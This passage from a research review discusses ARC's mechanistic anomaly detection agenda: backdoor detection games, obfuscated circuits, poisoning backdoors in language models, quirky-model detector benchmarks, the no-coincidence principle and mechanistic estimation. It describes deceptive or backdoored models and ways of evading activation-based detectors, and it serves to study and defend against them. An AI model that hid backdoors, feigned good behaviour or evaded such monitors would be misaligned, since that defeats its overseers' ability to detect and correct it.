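If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. The defender's chance of losing is proportional to *d*ε, up to constant factors, until it reaches one half. The defender therefore wins almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. For example, when *d* is 100 and ε is one in a million, the bounds in the proof imply that the defender can win at least 99.85% of the time. If ε is instead 1%, no strategy wins more than 50.5% of the time against the best attacker.

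The winning strategy uses only the function's inputs and outputs. The defender takes a small random sample of them and uses a learning algorithm to predict the output on the suspect input. It repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the actual output. Each sample contains roughly 1/(5ε) inputs, so the chance that it includes an input on which *f* and *f*\* disagree is at most a fifth. Most samples are therefore the same as *f* would have produced, and most votes give *f*'s answer. ARC's rule similarly leaves out whatever is rare and checks whether the rest still accounts for the output.

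This version of the strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy can reach any desired confidence once ε is small enough, where "small enough" means below one over some polynomial. An efficient learning algorithm makes the same voting strategy efficient. Every class that is efficiently PAC learnable is therefore efficiently defendable. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct" and describes an algorithm that, given random examples, will usually find a function that is right on nearly all inputs.)

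A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least when programs can consult a random oracle, an idealised source of random bits that every program shares. A class of 2ⁿ random functions cannot be learned efficiently, but any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot plant a backdoor. Christiano and colleagues then change the class so that each function's value can be overridden on one input, which gives the attacker a backdoor. The defender can still detect it by reading the function's description and checking whether the suspect input is the overridden one. They know of no natural class with this property.

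Decision trees come closest. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf labelled 0 or 1. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can win by counting how many different bits the tree checks before it reaches a leaf, and rejecting the input if there are too many. For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a confidence of 99%, the defender should reject at 17 bits or more, provided ε is below one in ten billion.

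The strategy works because the trigger reaches one leaf in *f* and one in *f*\*, and the two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves. If both leaves were shallow, many inputs would reach both, and the trees would disagree more often than the attacker is allowed. At least one leaf must therefore be deep. A random input seldom reaches a deep leaf in *f*, so the deep leaf is nearly always in *f*\*. The defender needs no sample inputs and takes about as long as the tree does to produce its output, which is faster than any learning algorithm.

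Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function arrived at its output. It is the nearest thing in the paper to what ARC wants for neural networks, but it does not extend easily even to logical formulas. One might hope to catch a trigger by checking whether any step in the formula receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. With four inputs, the original function is *x*₃*x*₄, which is 1 when the last two inputs are both 1. The backdoored version is

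((*x*₁ ∨ *x*₂*x*₄)*x*₂ ∨ *x*₃*x*₄)*x*₃,

where ∨ means "or". It differs from the original only on the input 1110. The pattern extends to any number of inputs, and however long the formula becomes, every step receives every combination of values at least an eighth of the time when the inputs are random. Nothing looks rare at any single step. If one rewrites the formula as *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ ∨ *x*₃*x*₄, the backdoor is the part *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, which becomes rarer as the formula grows. The detector may therefore have to find the right way to describe a computation before it can see that part of it is unusual.

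### Obfuscated circuits

Christiano and colleagues prove that for polynomial-size circuits, a class that covers essentially every efficient computation, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This holds even if the backdoor changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. It also assumes that there is efficient indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a circuit without changing its behaviour so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent circuits it came from. A defender with unlimited time would still win.

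Each backdoored circuit in this theorem's proof has a very simple discriminator, which checks whether the input is the trigger. A breaker therefore can't use the theorem to refute the conjecture that any two distinct mechanisms have an efficient discriminator. The theorem shows that no efficient strategy can find this discriminator from the circuit. In Benton's terms, if its assumptions hold, it refutes the strict form of findability but not existence.

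Christiano had already considered obfuscation in a 2022 comment on the Alignment Research Center post. His example is an obfuscated version of the circuit that outputs 1 if *A* or *B* is true. An efficient discriminator exists, which undoes the obfuscation and checks *A* and *B*. It is hard to find from the obfuscated circuit alone, but Christiano does not count this as a violation of the conjecture. He also suggests a slightly stronger conjecture, that a discriminator always exists and takes roughly no more bits to specify than the circuit. The example is consistent with this too, because the circuit must contain the secret key in some form and so needs more bits than the discriminator.

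This reply defends the conjecture but does not give the vault's owners a working detector. A discriminator can be short and still infeasible to find, like a 256-bit secret key that nobody could find by trying every possibility. Its length matters only if the process that produced the circuit could also have produced the discriminator, which Christiano assumes when he calls scrambled circuits harmless.

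The defender in the game also receives no explanation of how the function works, whereas ARC's method assumes that someone has found one for the trusted behaviour. If that explanation described the circuit as it was before obfuscation, the backdoor would be easy to see. Obfuscation therefore mainly threatens the search for explanations, and the theorem does not show that the rule fails once an explanation is available.

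### What access to training changes

Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers already struggle to reverse engineer them. But a model's developers can examine the whole training process, including the data, while the defender in the game has only the finished function. In the proof, a defender who had the secret key the attacker used to build the circuit could easily detect the trigger by computing the original function and comparing its output with that of the function they received.

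This suggests building the explanation during training instead of afterwards, when the weights may completely hide the structure that needs explaining. An untrained network has no structure to recover, and each training step changes the weights only slightly, so the explanation needs only a slight revision each time. If training ever used something like the key, the explanation could record it at that point. This does not help if training arrives at an obfuscated mechanism without passing through a clear one. The theorem doesn't cover that possibility, because its attacker writes the circuit directly instead of training it.

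Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that training does limit the attacker in one special case, where the trigger condition can reach the model only through training labels that mark each input as a trigger or ordinary. A training procedure that installs the backdoor has then learned the condition from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the condition is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install the backdoor.

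Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of sixteen numbers, and the attacker kept the trigger condition secret. In one version, the condition was a large number in a single secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders reached 85–93%. In the other version, the condition depended on a secret weighted sum of all sixteen numbers. The attackers' models memorised much of their training data, but both they and the defenders did no better than chance on new inputs.

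This supports Christiano's view that whatever learned a mechanism could also have learned to recognise it, but only for a defender who has labelled examples of the trigger. The owners of the vault have no such examples of tampering. The predictor might learn about tampering from ordinary, unlabelled footage, and the owners need to catch the first case. Kaneko also excludes backdoors that enter through the weights or the randomness used in training, and all known cryptographic backdoors enter in such ways.

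The random trigger also weakens the analogy, because a deceptive model betrays its overseers when it sees signs that training is over, not on a randomly chosen input. The voting strategy may work only because the trigger is random, and it relies on the same kind of learning that produced the deceptive model. Christiano and colleagues expect mechanistic defences to transfer better, because they might detect the part of the model that checks whether it is still in training. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* likewise describes the theorems' lessons as limited by the strength of the analogy.

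### Quirky language models

ARC considers backdoors much more artificial than the distinction between a real diamond and a doctored picture. It would also like tests on behaviour that a language model naturally produces for more than one reason. For example, a character in a story may give a wrong answer because the model has not learned the right one, or because the model predicts that the character would not know it. Scoring a detector on such cases is hard unless someone knows which reason applied. "Quirky" language models are a compromise, because researchers train both reasons into the model.

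In December 2023, the AI research group EleutherAI introduced models trained to answer questions as accurately as possible when the prompt named Alice, and by a fixed but unreliable rule when it named Bob. Its researchers measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A simple detector averaged 0.95, but it could have done this by detecting the name. With a variety of names, the task became harder on some datasets. The best average was 0.87 for detectors that scored each case as it arrived and 0.94 for detectors that first had access to the whole unlabelled test set.

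*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) extended this work by testing Llama 3.1 8B as well as Mistral 7B. It used 16 names that called for accurate answers and 16 that called for the faulty rule. The trusted data contained only accurate answers to the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the names. The test data contained both kinds of answer to the hardest quarter, with names the detectors had not seen. A detector therefore had to respond to the change in method while ignoring the change in difficulty.

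Most of the detectors look for unusual values inside the network. One measures how far the activations for a new case lie from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted cases vary. Another compares a case with its nearest neighbours in the trusted data. Others use attribution, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network's activity were replaced, for example with its average value. The table shows the average AUROC across detectors and the best single result for each task.

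| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
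| Logical inference from text | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Detection was easy on arithmetic, but on Llama it was close to chance for most other tasks. The "best" columns overstate how well a defender would do, because the defender would have to know in advance which detector to use.

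Some of the low scores have ordinary explanations. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true" and over 99% of the hard ones "false", so every test question looked unusual. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule on the inference, science and hemispheres tasks, so there was little to detect. It did learn the rule on the populations and sentiment tasks, but the detectors still did poorly there.

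Trying more detectors of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Across tasks and layers, the scores of different types of activation-based detectors were strongly correlated (0.97 and 0.99). Attribution gave somewhat different results, with a correlation of 0.60, but combining it with activations did not improve detection.

The most encouraging result for ARC comes from questions where the faulty rule gives the correct answer, so both mechanisms produce the same output, as honest protection and tampering do in the vault. On Mistral, the best detector with access to the whole test set still scored 0.93 on these questions, compared with 0.96 on questions where the answers differed.

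The detectors' failures don't count against the distinguishability conjecture. An efficient discriminator exists for every task, since anyone with the list of names can tell the cases apart by reading the prompt, but the detectors did not find one. The failures also don't count against ARC's rule, because none of these detectors constructs an explanation or drops part of one.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect anomalies from changes in a model's loss (a measure of error) rather than from its activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the new case. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. A new case is suspect if its loss does not move with the loss on any trusted example.

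Their hardest backdoor had no fixed trigger word and made a model insult any user whose biography suggested they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, while the best of four detectors based on activations scored 0.76. Keenan and colleagues also report that the new method separates the two ways of answering in quirky models. But it requires trusted examples whose mechanisms, not only their outputs, are known to be normal, and it takes much more computation than the older detectors.

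### Averages and searches

Even a score of 0.98 measures performance only on the cases researchers tested, whereas the planner in the vault searches for whichever plan looks best. If a detector misses one tampering plan in a hundred and the search considers ten thousand of them, about a hundred will get past the detector. Hilton (2024) argues similarly in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current training methods are good at improving average performance on the training distribution but give no good guarantees for the worst case.

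Average results can still guide the search for a worst-case method. Consistent success across many unrelated mechanisms would suggest that different mechanisms usually leave different traces. If a model has learned both mechanisms but no detector does much better than chance, as with city populations on Llama, a breaker can study that case as a possible counterexample. The breaker would still have to show that no efficient discriminator could succeed, or that every large enough part of the explanation covers both mechanisms.

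An experiment gets closer to the worst case if someone tries to defeat the detector. ARC suggests making the defender commit to an algorithm before the attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. If the defender reliably won, ARC would regard this as meaningful evidence that mechanisms inside a model can be distinguished.

Keenan and colleagues include a limited test of this kind. They trained a model to keep its activations similar with or without the trigger, a technique other researchers had developed to defeat detectors. The four detectors based on activations scored between 0.37 and 0.91, while the new method scored 1.00. But a fair test of the new method would target the correlations it measures rather than activations. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must mostly use weight changes that barely affect trusted behaviour, since otherwise ordinary testing would expose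 it. An attacker who knew their method would try to build a backdoor that shares more of its weights with normal behaviour while leaving that behaviour intact.

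## The objection that normal behaviour may have no short explanation

The replies so far assume that somebody has found π, the explanation of the model's behaviour on the trusted data. A breaker can attack that assumption by describing a model whose normal behaviour has no explanation, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

The amount of computing needed to explain the predictor matters because the owners of the vault want to check the model they actually use. If explaining the predictor took a thousand times as much computing as training it, they would have to use a far weaker predictor or go without the check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants the search for π to take no more computing than training did, up to a constant factor. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) says the search would add 100% to the computing if it took as long as training, and describes this as a small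 increase to accept for avoiding catastrophe.

Suppose the search runs out of compute before finishing. In the earlier example with three reasons for a safe-looking diamond, it might have found only the most common one, that nobody tries to steal it. That reason covers 95% of the trusted behaviour, but the rule requires 99.9%. No sub-explanation qualifies, so the method gives no score. Raising ε to 0.05 would produce a score, but the method would then flag every attempted theft that was stopped.

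A search can also stop too early by accepting "the diamond looks safe" as a basic fact about the predictor. That fact covers all the trusted cases and has no parts for the rule to drop, but it also covers tampering, so the method misses every theft.

### Searching alongside training

In a 2022 post, ARC called the search for explanations its main technical risk but also gave reasons for hope. The explanation does not have to make sense to a person, which removes one of the hardest requirements in interpretability research. And once somebody has defined "explanation" and found a way to check one, the rest is a search for something a computer can easily score.

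The simplest argument that the search is feasible is that explanations might be no larger than models. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, has 175 billion parameters. If some explanation of why "happy" and "smile" are correlated in its output has at most 175 billion parameters, an exhaustive search through explanations takes no longer than an exhaustive search through models.

Nobody trains models by exhaustive search, so ARC also considers training that tries small random changes and keeps the ones that help. If the explanation never needs a larger change than the model does, keeping it up to date takes about as much computation as training. ARC thinks an argument that works for this kind of training would very plausibly extend to gradient descent.

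But explanations can be larger than models, as the same post shows with the Game of Life. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to write down, while a correlation between two sensors might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. Each cell is alive or dead, so specifying the pattern takes 250 bits. An exhaustive search for the pattern would take 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as long as one for the rules. The gap has no upper limit, because the patterns can get larger while the rules stay the same.

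ARC replies that one can find such patterns by running the model. Gliders cause a noticeable correlation only because large random grids often contain them, so someone who uses as much computation on random grids as the model does will find gliders just as quickly. A pattern of 250 specified cells would almost never appear all at once in a random grid. It could cause a noticeable correlation only if the rules tend to assemble it from more common pieces, and then a search that runs the rules would find it too.

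The claim is now that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding the model and running it. ARC called this plausible in 2022 and knew of no clear counterexample, but it had no proof. Coming across a glider is also easier than recognising that it causes the correlation, and the argument does not show how a search would recognise this.

The argument also requires access to training. As the theorem about obfuscated circuits showed, a structure that was plain during construction can be hidden in the finished weights. Matolcsi asks what happens if a company only adjusts a model that it trained years ago, when nobody was recording explanations. He thinks ARC's position was that this could make the plan fail, and that ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model.

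### Outrageous coincidences

Even a search that takes little compute fails if there is no explanation to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects one because of the no-coincidence principle, which its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Gowers asked why mathematicians believe some statements they cannot prove. For example, they believe that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of pi. They know of no reason for one digit to be more common than the others, and without a reason, a surplus of sevens would be an outrageous coincidence.

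ARC holds the stronger belief that every surprising mathematical statement has an explanation not much longer than the statement itself, when written in the right formal language. Its main example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Roughly one in log *n* numbers near *n* is prime. If whether *n* is prime were independent of whether *n* + 2 is, both would be prime about once in (log *n*)² numbers, which adds up to infinitely many pairs. A proof might be extremely long, but mathematicians generally find this short argument convincing.

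The principle allows for some coincidences to happen by chance. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes ten bits to specify and should occur 1% of the time. Ten bits distinguish 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten should occur by chance, and ARC does not claim that those ten have a reason. It expects a reason only when coincidences are much more common than that.

Matolcsi recalls that ARC's researchers tried the principle on many famous theorems and conjectures and nearly always found a short argument. The most worrying exception was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Here is one of size four:

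| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The conjecture is that a Hadamard matrix exists for every size that is a multiple of four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but nobody at ARC could find a simple argument for it.

Mathematicians can construct Hadamard matrices of size 20 with algebra, even though the presumption of independence suggests that none exist. Two random rows of 20 entries agree in exactly ten places about 18% of the time, and a table with 20 rows has 190 pairs of rows. If each pair met this condition independently, the expected number of Hadamard matrices among all 2⁴⁰⁰ tables of this size would be about 10⁻²³. The known constructions cover only some multiples of four, so an argument for the conjecture would have to identify something that works for every multiple of four.

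Matolcsi concludes that ARC must believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation everyone has missed. He calls this "an awkward thing" to have at the foundation of an alignment agenda. One unexplained conjecture does not refute the principle, but it shows how a breaker could construct a counterexample in which a model learns to rely on a mathematical pattern because it held in thousands of cases. To explain the model's success, the search would have to find a reason for the pattern that mathematicians have not found.

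### A version one could prove or refute

In 2023, ARC stated the principle for reversible circuits. A reversible circuit turns every string of bits into a different string of the same length, so the output determines the input. A random reversible circuit on 3*n* bits has 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros. Each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of being a hit, meaning that its output also ends in *n* zeros, so one expects about 2ⁿ hits. When *n* is 10, the expected number is 1,024, and the chance of getting none is less than one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

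A circuit with no hits is therefore an outrageous coincidence unless something in its structure prevents them. As Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, set it out, the conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier *V*(*C*, π) with two properties:

- If the circuit *C* has no hits, there is an explanation π that *V* accepts.
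- For 99% of random circuits, there is no explanation that *V* accepts.

The verifier cannot try all the relevant inputs, because their number grows exponentially with *n*. It is allowed to wrongly accept up to about 1% of random circuits, so an explanation need not be a proof.

Dunbar and Aaronson think that proving the conjecture would be evidence that rare behaviours leave a detectable structure, and that refuting it would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common. *A computational no-coincidence principle* calls ARC's belief in the conjecture "at least partly load-bearing" for its agenda, but says ARC has not worked on it directly for a while. An earlier version of the conjecture, about counting triangles in random graphs, turned out to be true for a relatively uninteresting reason.

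The conjecture is hard to refute by exhibiting a circuit, because a short proof that the circuit has no hits would itself be an explanation. Neyman suggests instead showing that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying that circuit. He also reports experiments with small reversible circuits, generated as a commenter had suggested, whose lack of hits was obvious from their structure. These results support the conjecture only mildly, since the difficult cases would be large circuits.

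Dunbar and Aaronson want a version for neural networks. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show that a random network's outputs on different inputs become nearly independent, like a random function's, exactly when each unit's function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. In their conjecture, a network has *n* inputs, each 1 or −1, and *n* outputs, and a hit is a choice of input values that makes every output negative. They say they are "agnostic" about whether the conjecture is true.

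Taken literally, their version seems to fail for a trivial reason. Each input is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are only 2ⁿ inputs, so the expected number of hits is about one rather than a huge number. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of random networks have no hits, so no verifier could accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. Using half as many outputs would make networks with no hits rare again, and the question would again be interesting.

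Even a proof of the conjecture for neural networks would show only that explanations exist. The owners of the vault would still need a practical way to find one, and the explanation would have to divide into parts.

### Facts with no explanation inside the model

A model trained on real data also learns facts that have no mathematical explanation. Matolcsi's example is that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". A full explanation would include the 2008 election and everything that led to it, but that history is not inside GPT-2. For someone studying the model, the pairing is an empirical regularity, a fact about the data that the model has learned and that nothing inside it explains further. Any explanation of the model has to take such facts as given.

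Matolcsi worries that there is no clear limit on which patterns π can take as given. "The model behaves well when asked to" is also a pattern that holds throughout its tests. If π can take this pattern as given, it need not contain the reasoning behind the good behaviour, and the method cannot detect whether that reasoning has changed.

While Matolcsi was at ARC, it hoped to invent a loss function that scores explanations, so that it would not have to draw a line between what needs explaining and what can be taken as given. The search for explanations would have a budget equal to some percentage of the computing used in training, and would start with whatever was most important and easiest to explain. ARC hoped it would reach everything that could hide deception before the budget ran out. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" would be treated like an axiom. But if the model was only pretending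 to behave well, its good behaviour would break down easily into "the model wants power" and "behaving well in tests helps it get power". Matolcsi saw no good plan for creating a language of explanations with these properties.

His example of apples and the Moon shows how the search could go wrong in the other direction. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. An explanation that derives both facts from gravity seems better than one that lists them. But if the loss function rewards that improvement, the search may use up its compute budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. A search for explanations that go beyond what the model has learned can take arbitrarily more compute than training, and may run out before it finds the deception.

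The natural remedy is to explain only as much as the model knows. Matolcsi is not sure this makes sense. ARC was then studying small networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list, and he thinks it is nonsensical to ask what such a network understands.

In the discussion below his post, one defender of the plan compares it to ordinary training. Nobody had to specify that a language model should memorise Barack Obama's name but learn a general rule about falling fruit, because gradient descent made that trade-off while reducing the loss. The defender hopes for a loss function for explanations that would make the same trade-offs, and so would treat a fact as basic only if training did. Deception would not be basic, because a deceptive model deceives for a reason.

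Matolcsi replies that he is not very surprised that training with a preference for simplicity learns a useful picture of the world, but that such a preference does not rule out scheming. An explanation must reliably account for the scheming, even if the scheming does not affect the model's performance and accounting for it makes nothing simpler. It must also leave out the countless other things that do not affect performance. He still does not see what would make a search find an explanation that does both. The analogy with training makes it plausible that a search could learn which facts to take as given, but it does not answer this objection.

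Another ARC researcher at first hoped to leave data aside and explain networks in purely mathematical settings. A generator network fed with random numbers would produce the inputs, and a second network would define catastrophe by classifying the model's actions. Every question about the model would then be mathematical. But someone would have to train the generator on real data, so it would contain the same unexplained facts. He eventually agreed that any realistic application has to deal with empirical regularities, though he still expected them to be easier to handle once ARC had a working notion of explanation.

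### A chess network and exhaustive search

Matolcsi's chess example uses no data. It comes from a simplified problem that ARC often used, in which the owners have a slow model they trust and a fast one they do not. An anomaly is any case where the two would give different answers, so the term is unambiguous. The task is to detect anomalies in about the time the fast model takes, without running the slow one.

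Suppose the slow model is minimax, which examines every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and picks the move with the best guaranteed result. It plays perfectly but takes exponential time. The fast model is a strong neural network. The two often choose the same move, and the owners want to know when the network is deliberately playing a bad one. As Matolcsi understood it, ARC's vague idea was to match parts of the fast model with parts of the slow one that play the same role. He cannot imagine what parts of a neural network would match the steps of an exhaustive search.

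The example is convincing against that idea. The network and minimax agree because they are both good at chess, not because they work in similar ways. A network might take a queen because having an extra queen usually wins, whereas minimax takes it after following every line of play. Explaining the agreement would require showing from the rules of chess why an extra queen usually wins, and exhaustive search may be the only known way to show this completely.

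The example is less damaging to the original method, which never compares the network with minimax. A network that loses deliberately has presumably computed which move is better and then played a worse one. As in Christiano's reply to Varma, a sub-explanation could hold fixed the step where the network plays the better move, and would then fail to cover the bad one. But this requires an explanation of how the network finds good moves, which may still depend on facts about chess that take a lot of computation to derive.

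### Explaining everything that is computed

The 2026 reply to Matolcsi, probably by Christiano, changes the plan in response to these cases. According to the reply, ARC used to think that some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, might count as unexplained regularities. The author found this frightening because a method that accepts a queen's value without a reason might also accept "the model tells the truth" without one.

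This is why ARC adopted its stricter standard, which lets only facts about outside data go unexplained. For chess, ARC should be able to work out how much less likely a network is to beat a particular opponent after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing a batch of games. Wu and colleagues call a similar consequence of ARC's views bold: one could estimate how often one chess network would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play.

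This means that ARC can no longer call the value of a queen an empirical regularity if it cannot find a short explanation for it, though this does not show that such an explanation exists. The reply describes the new position as bolder and easier to falsify.

It also drops the idea of a budget that the search must divide among competing questions. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(*X* | π), which estimates a quantity *X* using an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G*ₘ*(*X* | π), where *m* is the available compute. If *X* has no particular structure, π can be empty, and the estimate improves as *m* grows. If *X* depends on the structure of a trained network, π describes that structure. ARC hopes that a network with a trillion parameters has a single explanation of about a trillion parameters that helps with typical questions about the network. A very specific question that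 takes *n* bits to state may need another *n* bits of advice.

*Competing with sampling* gives an example of what π can leave out. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple argument gives an estimate of 0.5 for its average output, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 random inputs. Now suppose π includes the fact that only the first ten bits matter. The estimator can then try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and find that about 49% give 1. π doesn't need to explain why the figure is 49%, because a random circuit that depends on only ten bits would often be that far from half by chance.

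It is less clear what form π should take for a trained network. A researcher's overview of the Alignment Research Center's work suggests some kind of compression, and discusses AlphaZero, which learned chess and other games by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules, the learning method and a random seed determines everything about AlphaZero. But this program is of little use for checking a move, because one would have to repeat all of the training first. An explanation therefore has to be quick to use as well as short, and the researcher suggests that π might combine the short program with a series of longer programs that run faster.

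### Simple facts about data

For the remaining empirical regularities, the 2026 reply proposes a preference for simplicity instead of a dividing line. A tiny part of a language model's parameters can store the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the statement "this model always behaves well" is about as complex as the model, because it refers to the whole model. The author admits that the data could come from a process that discards every example on which the model would misbehave, but argues that no sensible learner would adopt such a complicated hypothesis. ARC wants a large collection of simple facts about the data and an explanation that derives the model's good behaviour from them.

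Sometimes no simpler facts explain the data. If each input is paired with the output of a random function, one can only list the pairs. The author thinks this is harmless, because a model has to do interesting internal computation, such as planning, before it can be misaligned, and ARC intends to explain that computation.

ARC still has to choose which facts about the data to learn, so Matolcsi's problem of dividing up effort remains on a smaller scale. ARC plans to learn them much as the model does, until they are enough to predict the model's loss. This is a reasonable answer to the case of apples and the Moon. If the connection between the two was never useful enough for the model to learn, a similar learner probably would not learn it either. But this depends on how similar the learner is, since one with a slightly stronger preference for simple facts might still look for gravity.

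The same approach covers tools. If the model uses a calculator, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) will learn from data that the calculator gives correct answers, without explaining how it works. The ARC researcher treats the model differently from the outside world because training has heavily optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature in that way. People can therefore safely learn from samples how many users want help with homework, but should not assume from samples that a model is honest.

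The researcher makes an exception for data that somebody has poisoned. A breaker could also choose data that contain the work of other AI systems. Suppose a company trains a model on answers from an earlier model, and keeps only those that looked good to its overseers. It is then a simple fact about the data that the answers look good, even if the earlier model sometimes made them look good by deceiving the overseers. The builder could treat the earlier model as another computation to explain, but would need a record of how the company trained it.

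ARC has not tested its approach on data. The reply says that it should be quick to test once ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings, but that the changes make the earlier steps of the agenda look much more ambitious. Matolcsi responded that he was no longer close enough to the work to engage constructively.

### Estimates that beat sampling

An advantage of the new plan is that researchers can measure progress by comparing their estimates with sampling. According to ARC's matching sampling principle, an estimator that works from the network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling with the same amount of compute.

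To state it, let *f* be a network that takes a context *c* and a random input *x*, and let *N* be the number of runs that sampling could afford. For every network there should be an explanation π, no larger than the network up to a constant factor, with which an estimator G runs in about the time of *N* runs and satisfies

E*_c*[(G − E*ₓ*[*f*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ (1/*N*) E*_c*[Var*ₓ* *f*(*c*, *x*)].

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the error of sampling. The contexts prevent π from simply containing the right answer, because it cannot contain the answers for every possible context.

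The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that inputs it has not checked resemble those it has. Suppose a simple argument predicts an average output of zero, but a hundred checked inputs out of 2ⁿ all give 1. A sampler would estimate 1, while a mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/2ⁿ unless π included a reason for the other inputs to give 1. The difference matters because a model could behave well in every test and badly elsewhere.

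ARC's "train and explain" version of the principle states the compute requirement mathematically. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that sees the same random choices, takes at most a constant factor more time than training, and outputs a π good enough for the estimator. A breaker could refute this version by finding a training algorithm for which no such explaining algorithm exists.

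By late 2025, Alignment Research Center researchers had estimators that competed with sampling on several random problems. One problem was to estimate the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of many randomly chosen planes. They had also made progress on a network with one hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. They did not expect cumulant propagation to work on this network, because the important correlations may be of high order, so they supplied certain coefficients as part of π. They believed that an explainer could learn these coefficients during training, but had not yet found an efficient general way to turn them into an estimate.

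Wu and colleagues have since published the work on random networks, whose main result appeared earlier with cumulant propagation. They also tested rare events, which are closer to ARC's concern with catastrophes. They changed the last layer so that each unit gave 1 only if its input exceeded 3, then estimated how often this happened. They compared their estimates with those from 5,695 samples. Sampling does worse than always guessing a probability of zero once the true probability falls below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of arithmetic, their method had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower.

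The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. With 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues' best algorithms beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, but did worse than sampling in networks with eight when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method does less well when measured by running time, because the current code spends most of its time on steps that account for few of those operations.

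The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a larger random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates have good guarantees only for random networks. The researchers do not know whether mechanistic estimates can match sampling for very deep networks, or for narrow ones when the required accuracy is very high. Trained networks and inputs from real data, instead of a formula, remain key challenges.

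The most important limit for the vault is still that these random networks had learned nothing, so π is empty. The results support the claim that G*ₘ*(*X*) can handle unstructured detail, but they do not test whether anyone can find a π for a network that has learned something. The Alignment Research Center researcher says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of that kind, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Matolcsi said in 2025 that he would be extremely impressed by a method that explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that he would then have some hope for realistic models.

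## The objection that honest but new behaviour is flagged

Even if the search succeeds and the vault's owners have an explanation π that divides into parts, the method might be useless because it flags honest plans as well as every case of tampering. A worst-case solution to ELK has to accept enough good plans for the AI system to do its job, so a breaker can win by describing a world in which the method rejects them all.

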